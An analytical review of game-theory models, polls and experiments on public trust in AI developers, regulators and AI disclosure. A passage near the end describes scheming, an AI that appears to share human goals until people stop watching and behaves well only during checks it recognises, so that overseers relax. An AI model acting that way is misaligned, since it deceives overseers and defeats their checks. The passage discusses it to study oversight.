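An unsafe developer that meets any kind of checker makes one sale and then loses the customer, so over ten rounds it earns a tenth of what it otherwise would. The model represents public discipline as this lost business. The penalty represents fines or liability, and a developer pays it only if someone uses the product.

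Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes. In the first, developers make unsafe AI and nobody adopts it. This is stable whenever unsafe AI does users more harm than good, however large the penalty, because a developer who switched to safety would pay for it and still have no customers, and a user who tried a product would be worse off. In the second, everybody adopts unsafe AI. This is stable if users are better off with the unsafe product than with nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, everybody adopts safe AI, which is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

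None of these conditions depends on how much effort checking takes. In the good outcome, nobody checks, because every developer is safe and users do better by saving the effort. The penalty, rather than public vigilance, therefore keeps the good outcome in place.

This gives checking a smaller role than the paper's own summary does, which says that safe and widely adopted AI also requires users who are able to check at least occasionally. The two can be reconciled because more than one outcome may be stable at the same penalty, and checking then affects which one a society reaches.

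### A worked example

This example uses the payoff table from Bashir and colleagues, but the numbers and calculations are illustrative and not theirs. Suppose that a developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts its system, safety costs 1, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5 and there are ten rounds. A safe developer earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round from users who never check, while an unsafe one earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so being unsafe is more profitable. If users check every round, the safe developer still earns 3 per round, but the unsafe one makes only one sale, worth 3.5, which averages 0.35 per round.

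If a share *x* of users never check and the rest keep checking, the unsafe developer earns 0.35 + 3.15*x*, which passes 3 when *x* reaches about 0.84. Building unsafe AI is therefore worthwhile for the developer only when more than about 84% of users have stopped checking. This supports the consent argument, because the roughly 16% who still check can protect everyone else. Only records of real users' behaviour can show whether at least 16% of them keep checking.

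A larger penalty makes the minority unnecessary. With a penalty of 1.5, an unsafe developer earns only 2.5 from users who never check, less than the 3 it could earn by being safe. Any penalty above 1, the cost of safety, gives developers a reason to be safe even if the public trusts them blindly.

Suppose a safe product gives the user a benefit of 2 per round and an unsafe one does 2 worth of harm. A user who adopts an unsafe developer's product without checking suffers that harm in all ten rounds, while one who always checks suffers it once and leaves. Checking therefore saves an average of 1.8 per round if the developer is unsafe and nothing if the developer is safe. If a check reduces the user's payoff by 0.09, it is worthwhile once more than 5% of developers are unsafe (0.09 ÷ 1.8).

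If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.9, the threshold rises to 50%. But when half of all developers are unsafe, the harm from blind adoption cancels out the benefit, and a user does just as well to adopt nothing. Blind adoption is best below 50% and adopting nothing is best above it, so checking every round is never the best choice. With the settings that Bashir and colleagues use, the two groups who check only part of the time still do best when about 36% to 68% of developers are safe. Outside that range, users either trust blindly or adopt nothing.

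Making checks easier clearly helps, which is one argument for laws that make developers disclose their test results, but it does not solve the problem. In the version of the example where checking is easy, developers stay safe only if at least 16% of users check, but users check only if more than 5% of developers are unsafe. If every developer were safe, checking would no longer be worthwhile, users would stop, and some developers would become unsafe again. When the penalty is weak, the share of unsafe developers tends to fluctuate around 5%. People might tolerate that rate in a market for travel chatbots, but it would be far too high for systems that could escape human control.

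The example also assumes that a check exposes an unsafe product after a single round. If users needed nine of the ten rounds to find out, an unsafe developer would earn 3.15 per round even from people who checked constantly, so building unsafe AI would be worthwhile however closely the public checked. This matters for frontier developers because users may never encounter a model's most serious faults in ordinary work.

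### What happened in the simulations

Bashir and colleagues also ran the game from an even mixture of strategies. They set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the penalty was too small to make developers build safely, and whether they did depended on the users. A safe product was worth 4 to users.

When each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers quickly became safe and stayed that way. When a check reduced the payoff by 0.5, the population cycled. Users became less wary, developers began making unsafe AI, and warier strategies spread until developers made safe AI again. When the reduction was 1, most users at first adopted AI without checking because checks took too much of their payoff. Developers exploited them, and the users stopped adopting. The simulation ended close to the outcome in which developers make unsafe AI and nobody adopts it.

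A second set of simulations used reinforcement learning, in which each player learns from its own results instead of copying others. Bashir and colleagues randomly paired 100 simulated users with 100 developers. Each player kept a running estimate of what every strategy earned, usually chose the one with the highest estimate, and picked one at random 1% of the time.

Safety held up better here. Even when a check cost 1, enough cautious trusters remained among the blind adopters to keep developers from switching to unsafe AI. Few were needed because, at these settings, unsafe AI stops being worthwhile for developers if about 11% of users check (again a calculation from the payoff table, not a figure in the paper). At a cost of 1.5, more developers became unsafe, and at 2 the checkers disappeared, developers became unsafe and users left.

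The result depended on how the players learned. When they experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. When they learned faster and experimented only 0.1% of the time, safety had already collapsed at a cost of 1. Fast learners found that blind trust avoided the cost of checking, so they stopped checking before seeing the consequences.

Players who experiment still do some checking even when it does not benefit them. Journalists, academics and hobbyists who test AI systems out of curiosity may play a similar role. That is a reason to value them, but it would be rash to rely on their curiosity when a penalty could keep people checking.

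Penalties are not always enough either. When Bashir and colleagues set their model so that even unsafe AI left users slightly better off, users adopted AI widely with or without the trusting strategies, and safety depended on strong punishment. When unsafe AI harmed users, it was still possible that nobody would adopt AI, however large the penalty. A society where this happened would need another way to convince people to try a safe product, most obviously independent testing.

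### Who makes the regulator act

In *Trust or Check?*, the penalty is a number that nobody has to decide to impose. *Trust AI regulation*, a model that first appeared in 2024, treats regulators as players with their own interests. They can enforce the rules, which costs money, or cut corners. Users can trust and adopt an AI system or refuse it, and developers can choose whether to comply.

In the basic version, regulators never gain by enforcing the rules. They receive their funding when people adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement always costs them something, and more when they have to punish somebody. Regulators that don't enforce therefore do better, the others copy them, and developers have no reason to comply. Raising the fine for unsafe developers changes nothing, because no regulator imposes it.

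This undermines the worked example's result that a penalty above the cost of safety protects even a public that trusts blindly. A regulator has to impose the penalty, and if the public trusts the regulator blindly too, the regulator has no reason to do so.

*Trust AI regulation* tests two remedies. The first is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce another cycle. When developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch and earn no rewards, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe developers return.

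The second remedy works better. Users learn how well each regulator has performed and adopt AI only under a good one, so a lazy regulator loses its users and the funding that comes with them. If all users are this discerning and all developers comply, a regulator gains from enforcing the rules as long as its funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. In simulations with funding of 4, the population settled on effective regulation, safe development and trust when enforcement cost 0.5, but not when it cost 5. At the higher cost, discerning users were less likely to adopt AI at all in cases where even unsafe AI would have been of some use.

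The cost condition is a serious one for frontier AI. *Trust AI regulation* points out that evaluators need expensive computing hardware and must compete with developers for skilled staff, and it suggests that governments pay for this capacity. The model also assumes that users know which regulators do good work, but many people could not name the body that regulates AI in their country, let alone judge its work.

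Tying a regulator's income to adoption also rewards the regulator for looking effective, and exposing a serious danger might frighten away the users who fund it. Public funding would weaken the incentive to hide such dangers, but discerning citizens would then have to act as voters instead of customers. Either way, people can safely stop checking developers only if somebody continues to monitor the regulator.

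Other researchers have replaced the imitating players with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), AI agents play a similar game among users, developers and regulators. Such experiments can show how AI agents respond to the incentives, but they can't replace evidence about people.

### When controversies feed on themselves

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) uses "trust" in a different sense, to mean an attitude, people's confidence in the AI systems that governments use. The paper models whether this confidence recovers after a scandal, and its model does not include checking.

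The model has two equations. The first calculates a person's trust in the next period from what their contacts think, their own original disposition and how strongly they react to current controversies. The second calculates the intensity of controversy from a constant background rate plus the effects of past trust and past controversies, which fade over time. Controversy erodes trust, and the level of trust in turn affects how much attention the next controversy gets.

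At least while the link between trust and controversy is weak, whether a disturbance fades depends mostly on the share of past controversy that people still remember a period later and on how much new controversy each existing one generates. If these two numbers add up to less than about 1, the disturbance fades. For example, if people retain 50% and existing controversies generate another 40%, then 90% of a disturbance is left after one period and about 35% after ten. If existing controversies generate 60% instead, the disturbance grows by about 10% a period and is about 2.6 times its original size after ten. Consistent with this, Lai and colleagues find that with memory at 0.5, the system stopped recovering once the rate of new controversy reached about 0.50.

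This condition does not depend on people's original level of trust, so a highly trusting public can be close to breakdown and a suspicious one can be stable. High trust in an opinion poll would therefore not show that public acceptance could survive the next accident.

In this model, stability means only that people return to their usual attitude, and Lai and colleagues caution that recovery does not show that an AI system deserves trust. People may have calmed down because somebody fixed the fault, or because they gave up complaining. For human control, a quick recovery could even be a bad sign. The checkers in *Trust or Check?* discipline an unsafe developer by staying away for the remaining rounds, and a public that forgot the scandal after one round would put little pressure on the developer.

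Lai and colleagues' model deserves less weight than the others on the question of control. It includes no developers who could respond to public anger and no measure of whether an AI system is safe. Lai and colleagues simulate groups of five or ten people and have not calibrated the model against real data. They also assume that higher trust adds to later controversy, reasoning that people pay more attention when something they relied on fails. This is plausible, but they present it as a modelling choice, not an established fact.

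### What the models leave out

The users in *Trust or Check?* respond only to harm to themselves. An AI system that does excellent work for its users but carries a small risk of catastrophe for everybody would therefore count in the payoff table as a product that benefits users even when it is unsafe. Users would do better to adopt such a system without checking, whatever the cost of checking and even if every developer is unsafe, because those who check bear that cost and then give up a useful product. Consumer vigilance therefore provides no protection, and only a penalty larger than the cost of safety would make developers careful.

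The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of gap as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. Including such harms in a model can change its conclusions. *Both eyes open* (2023), which studies competing regulators, found that overregulation stopped being an important concern once the harm that companies did not expect to bear was large enough.

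*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), however, suggests that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, unlike those of nuclear weapons. If so, self-interest would give developers some reason to limit these risks, but only if they recognised the danger. The same article lists as an open question whether users' trust slows down risky races or speeds them up.

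Checking also benefits people who don't do it. In the worked example, 16% of users did all the checking that kept developers honest for the other 84%. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that accepting AI output unchecked can make sense for each person and still create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's standards of evidence decline. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds that the ability to verify is a shared resource. People who hand their thinking over to AI lose practice, which leaves fewer people able to catch mistakes or train the next generation. Both arguments strengthen the case for the expert auditors that Knowles and Richards wanted.

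AI suppliers may invest too little in safety even when their customers are businesses, which might seem better placed than individuals to demand it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The agencies lose money when the chatbot misbehaves, so they invest in safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may underinvest because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates. This is discouraging because the supplier builds the powerful model. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic language or unqualified legal advice. It excludes catastrophic risks, where there is even less reason to expect customers' complaints to be enough.

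The repeated games also assume that there will be a next round, which an irreversible failure might rule out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about a technology either by expanding it, which may do permanent damage, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may also care less about the harm than the public does.

One proposed mechanism limits how far a company may expand in each period, and a regulator adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. This rule provably gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however far its interests diverge from the public's, within the range the model allows. The company may expand more slowly than the limit, which leaves it room to stop if bad news arrives and also benefits society. The mechanism does not rely on users' trust, but the proof requires a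 regulator that can see how far the company has expanded and stop it from going further.

Finally, the developers in *Trust or Check?* are either safe or unsafe throughout, and a check always reveals which. Perret and colleagues include a player who behaves well until the partner relaxes, then always cheats. They compare this to scheming, in which an AI system appears to share human goals during training but pursues different ones when people stop watching closely. A developer could likewise be careful only until the public was satisfied.

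Their formulas show that a cheat does more damage when a partner checks less often. In a game of 50 rounds, a partner who still checks one round in four catches the cheat after about 4 bad rounds on average, while one who checks one round in 25 suffers about 21. Trust spread in their simulations despite such cheats because occasional random checks limited the damage. But those checks work only if the cheat can't tell when they are coming. An AI system that could recognise a test would behave well during every check, and its overseers would take the clean record as a reason to check less.

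## What surveys show about public trust in AI

In these models, users abandon a developer once they discover that its product is unsafe, but in surveys, many people say they distrust AI companies and use their products anyway. Since 2022, researchers who measured both use and trust have mostly found that use rose while trust stagnated or fell.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. It used a panel that NORC recruits at random, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was moving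 too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. But supporters of both parties agreed about human control. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

People give up nothing by calling human control a priority, so a better test is whether they still support it when it involves a trade-off. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Britons gave a similar answer to a harder question in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). In April, pollsters asked 2,000 people to choose between closely regulating AI companies, even if that slowed innovation, and letting them develop AI as fast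 as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm. Of those asked, 66% chose regulation, 13% chose faster development, and the rest did not know.

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while only 3% had a lot. Americans trust the technology somewhat more, but in a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58% still said they trusted AI not much or not at all.

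People agree much less about who should control AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in early October to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies themselves.

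A University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults, also from October, found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Yet when asked about the building of data centres, 59% did not trust the national government at all to act in society's best interest, and 71% said the same of big technology companies. Many Americans therefore want a government they distrust to regulate companies they also distrust. Independent experts are more popular, but they cannot fine a company or block a release unless a government gives them the power.

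### How the question shapes the answer

Exact percentages in these polls deserve little weight, because small changes in a question can greatly change the results. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% thought that AI did more harm than good. Gallup asked about society in general and also offered the option that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

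Support for stopping AI development also depends on the options a survey offers. *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned the survey. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer a milder option when they have one.

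People are also more willing to support an AI regulator than to choose it over every alternative. An Ada Lovelace Institute poll found that 89% of Britons supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find*. But in a survey from across the Atlantic, only 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust, its makers even less trusted* (2026).

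Some survey questions also include an argument for one of the answers. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Someone who wants regulation for another reason, or who doubts that the risks are large, has no obvious way to answer.

Differences in timing and sampling also make the polls harder to compare. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure of 64% in September does not necessarily mean that concern had fallen, since the two pollsters used different panels. The general direction of opinion is much more reliable than any single figure. None of these polls found a majority in favor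 of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

### Whether trust follows trustworthiness

Public distrust can push AI developers to behave better only if people distrust the worse developers more. The survey reported by Euronews offers a little evidence that people distinguish between companies. Distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic at around 75%.

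These answers probably don't reflect much knowledge of how the companies behave. In the United States, 83% of people were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Amodei had called for binding tests of AI models, while Altman had argued that companies could regulate themselves. About two-thirds of people with an opinion of Amodei disliked him, and 63% of those with an opinion of Altman disliked him. These results give no sign that a chief executive gains much public favour by asking for stricter rules, though favourability is not quite the same as trust, and only 18% of the sample had a view of Amodei.

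Survey questions that ask directly about trustworthiness still measure opinion. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the leaders of major AI companies, but respondents answered without having inspected anything.

Changes over time are more revealing. Navigator found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, compared with 46% and 45% by 1 to 5 October. Most of the movement came from Republicans, whose net rating rose by 16 points, and from men aged 55 and over, whose net rating rose by 22. AI companies almost certainly didn't become that much more trustworthy in a month, and if they had, the change would probably not have been concentrated in these groups. President Trump had held a friendly summit with the industry a few weeks earlier, and loyalty to him is a likelier explanation, although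 the poll can't prove it.

Both groups had viewed AI about as favourably in December 2025 as they did in October, so the unusual month may have been September, when several AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. If so, people responded to a warning, but the effect wore off within weeks. A developer that expected the public to forget so quickly would have little reason to change its plans.

Support for regulation looks sturdier. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more. Support for regulation does not seem to depend on people disliking AI, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to base inspections on public support.

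A longer comparison also suggests that politics strongly influences trust. The Rutgers-led *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026 with answers to similar questions in late 2024. The share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure stayed at 46%. Supporters of both parties were judging the same technology, so a change in its quality cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. Here too, majorities in both parties (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans) still wanted strict regulation. The sample came from a non-random online panel, so the exact percentages are less certain than the reversal between the parties.

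The best evidence that trust responds to trustworthiness comes from people's growing experience of AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys from 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered the systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more careful after using the tools and encountering their limitations. That is plausible, but the first survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so many respondents probably had a different kind of technology in mind. AI systems also became much more capable over those two years, which on its own should have raised trust in their competence.

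### Heavy users and non-users

Using AI often does not seem to teach people how far to trust it. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and adults as a whole 48%, about what they would get by guessing. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Daily use evidently raises people's confidence more than their knowledge, and they learn almost nothing from it about how a company tests its next model.

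Frequent users feel better about AI. In the Navigator poll, 40% of them were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. This doesn't show that use creates trust, because people who already trust AI may use it more. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, which describes a survey of 3,727 British adults, reports that regular users were more trusting and optimistic, and also more likely to be younger, male and better paid.

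Young adults are an exception to the idea that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, compared with a fall from 31% to 27% among all adults. In Britain, members of Generation Z use AI more regularly than older people but are more likely to limit their use of it, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026).

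Daily AI users are almost as likely as non-users to want more regulation, so an AI company cannot assume that its customers oppose it. The University of Southern California survey found that 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of non-users. The share was highest, at 84%, among people who used AI less than once a month.

### Countries with strong and weak rules

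Americans' attitudes toward AI are not shared everywhere. Across the countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed their drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

In the largest study of national differences, Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded the study. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies.

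Gillespie and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of trust combined the belief that current laws were enough to make AI safe with the belief that governments, companies and other institutions would develop and use AI in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with −0.08 for worry about risks. A government might conclude that it could raise trust by regulating well.

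But this result concerns people's beliefs about regulation, which seem to have little to do with the laws they live under. Most respondents were unaware of any law or policy that applied to AI. Among high earners, 69% thought existing rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners, even though rich and poor people in the same country are subject to the same AI laws. In the 17 countries with earlier data, opinion on whether regulation was adequate did not change overall between 2022 and 2024, although the EU passed its AI Act in that period.

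National differences in opinion do not follow the strength of AI rules either. In Nigeria, which had no dedicated AI law, 74% of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 69% in China, which already had binding rules for generative AI. The figure was 35% in the United States, which had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and about the same in two countries covered by the Act, Germany (37%) and France (33%). This is a rough test because the Act's first obligations did not apply until February 2025, just after the survey, and a law that has had time to work might affect opinion more. Even so, high trust in a country is not good evidence that anyone there is supervising AI well.

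*Conditional Values* gives another reason to doubt that trust in institutions simply carries over to AI. It analyses provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked, among other things, whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% had never heard of AI, and about 57% of those with a view thought it was good. Believing that science and technology make the world better was the best predictor of a favourable view, and was among the leading predictors in every country.

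Confidence in institutions was linked to views of AI much less consistently. When *Conditional Values* sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, believing that institutions were competent and honest was associated with a favourable view of AI in only three of them. Sorting people differently changed the pattern. In the model that combined all the countries, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could even be associated with an unfavourable view of AI, after adjusting for other attitudes.

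The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different questions. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people had confidence in institutions to develop and use AI. People who like AI will tend to say yes to that and also say they trust AI, so the two answers tend to go together. The World Values Survey questions about institutions did not mention AI. Neither study can show what causes trust, but the weaker association in *Conditional Values* is a better guide to whether a well-respected government makes people favourable to AI.

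### Distrust and rising use

In March 2026, 51% of Americans said they used AI for research but only 21% trusted the results, according to *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, The Decoder's report on an earlier Quinnipiac poll. Surveys that repeated their questions found the same gap between use and trust growing over time.

| Survey | Period | Use of AI | Opinion of AI |
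|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries | 2022 to 2024 | Employees using it at work: 54% to 67% | Willing to rely on it: 52% to 43% |
| Rutgers, United States | Late 2024 to summer 2026 | Have used a major AI tool: 50% to 72% | Confident that it acts in the public interest: steady at 46% |
| Quinnipiac in The Decoder, United States | 2025 to March 2026 | Use it for research: 37% to 51% | Say it does more harm than good in daily life: 44% to 55% |

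A company can evidently be widely distrusted and still grow, which is a serious problem for the consent argument. Distrust would most obviously hurt a company by driving away customers, but Navigator found that 35% of Americans who view AI unfavourably use it every week. In the 47-country study, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and only 12% of those, or about 3% of all employees surveyed, gave distrust as a reason.

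One explanation is that people trust AI for some purposes and not others. Gillespie and colleagues found more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and effects on society. A person can sensibly ask a chatbot for a recipe while thinking its maker is reckless. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on a job, a loan or parole without human supervision. But employers, banks and courts will decide whether to respect the limits people want, and people's willingness to use chatbots gives those institutions no reason to do so.

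Another explanation is that refusing AI is difficult, and consent restrains a company very little if people cannot withdraw it. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults by King's College London and Responsible AI UK, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI.

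Defenders of the consent argument can reply that AI use might have grown even faster if people had trusted it more, which no survey can rule out. The British survey also found that 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, mostly over privacy and security, so distrust probably costs companies some business. Polls about AI in general would also miss customers who leave a careless company for a careful one. Such switching is probably rare for now, since most Americans do not recognise the names of the heads of two leading AI companies.

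People may also trust AI more in practice than they tell pollsters. Someone who says they distrust AI may still act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. If many people do this, surveys overstate how much scrutiny AI companies face.

### From opinion to votes

Politicians might still lose votes over distrust of AI, even if companies lose few customers. The demand for regulation gives politicians a reason to act, but few people rank AI among their main concerns. In October, 21% of Americans put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician can safely ignore what two-thirds of voters want on AI if most of them will choose a candidate based on grocery prices. And the 39% who trust neither party on AI cannot easily express their distrust by switching parties.

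A large majority can also hold a view for years without determining policy. Public Citizen's memo cites an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Three years later, according to Navigator, Trump argued at his summit that AI companies should regulate themselves. When a government does adopt a popular rule, a poll cannot show whether lawmakers were responding to public opinion or to the same events that alarmed the public.

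## Experiments on whether transparency produces well-placed trust

Experiments can show what causes trust, which polls cannot, because researchers decide at random who sees a disclosure, an explanation or a safety certificate. Experiments can also test separately whether transparency makes people trust more and whether it makes their trust more accurate, two questions that advocates of transparency often merge. A company looking for customers may care mainly about increasing trust, but public trust can work as a safeguard only if it is accurate.

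### The penalty for admitting AI use

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

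Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its output. It also fell among participants who used AI often, and a favourable view of technology reduced the drop only slightly.

In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. One group learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, so disclosure reduced trust by about 15%. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary), slightly below the 0.5 that researchers conventionally call a medium difference.

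The group that knew about ChatGPT also saw the director's conduct as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think the conduct first seems unusual, which then leads people to doubt its commitment and authenticity. They did not vary these impressions separately, so this order is a conjecture.

A fall in trust can be reasonable, since someone who learns that a chatbot drafted a dismissal letter learns something about how much effort the director made. But if two directors use ChatGPT for the same letter and only one discloses it, only that director loses trust, and people wrongly trust the secretive one more.

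Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty in an experiment with 547 people, both for messages that AI wrote and for messages that people wrote with its help. But *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising has had both positive and negative effects. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about the text's origin. Disclosure settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy. This result may be more relevant to AI companies, since much of the public is already suspicious of them.

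The most encouraging result comes from a very small experiment. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both kinds led readers to check sources more often. If this holds up in larger samples, a short notice can prompt people to verify what they read without making them trust it less.

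### The incentive to stay silent

People who disclose their AI use lose some trust, while those who stay silent risk losing more. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. Suppose that disclosure reduces trust by 16% and exposure reduces it by 32% (the second figure is invented for illustration). Anyone who thinks the chance of exposure is below 50% would then expect to lose less trust by staying silent.

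A rule that requires disclosure changes this calculation only if somebody catches those who break it. Otherwise, only honest people incur the penalty, so Schilke and Reimann recommend strictly enforcing any mandatory rule. They also suggest making AI use seem normal, which would shrink the penalty. That might suit an office where staff use AI to draft letters, but making dangerous faults seem normal would be a bad way to encourage their disclosure, because people ought to react to such faults.

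A frontier developer that discovers a fault in its model faces much the same choice. Announcing the fault damages its reputation now, and hiding it does more damage only if an employee, a journalist or an inspector reveals it later. Legal disclosure duties can make silence riskier. If they don't, the developers with the cleanest public records may be those that disclose least, and a public that judges companies by the failures they admit will trust the wrong ones.

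### Telling people that an AI is superhuman

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, tested the effect of disclosing that a system outperforms people, which is closer to worries about advanced AI. In the human part of the study, 32 people played the strategy game StarCraft II and rated their opponent from 1 to 5. Novices' trust averaged 4.80 when they knew that the AI was superhuman and 3.50 when they did not. Experts' trust was also higher when they knew (4.60 against 3.25), but intermediate players' trust was lower (3.00 against 3.75).

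All three groups thought the AI was less fair when they were given the disclosure. Novices, for example, rated its fairness 2.20 with disclosure and 3.50 without. The answers about trust and fairness are compatible because "trust" here included willingness to rely on the AI or play it again, and a player can be confident that an opponent is very good but still object to having to face it.

The study split 32 people across three skill levels and three conditions, so each average is based on about four players. Most of the paper's statistics come from simulated players generated with Google's Gemini model, which reacted much more strongly than the real ones. The study therefore only raises the possibility that a developer can increase reliance on its system by announcing how capable it is, even if the announcement is meant as a warning.

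### Explanations that make errors more convincing

A useful explanation makes people accept more of an AI system's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has made the system more persuasive without making their trust more accurate.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an AI assistant that helped them judge used-car prices and was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of its correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people catch its mistakes. Participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

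Some participants could also see two assessments behind the advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, participants who could see them accepted more of the correct advice than those who could not (80.0% compared with 70.8%), but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0% compared with 37.5%). Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors. People could make the same mistake about a frontier model that passes several safety tests if the tests share a flaw.

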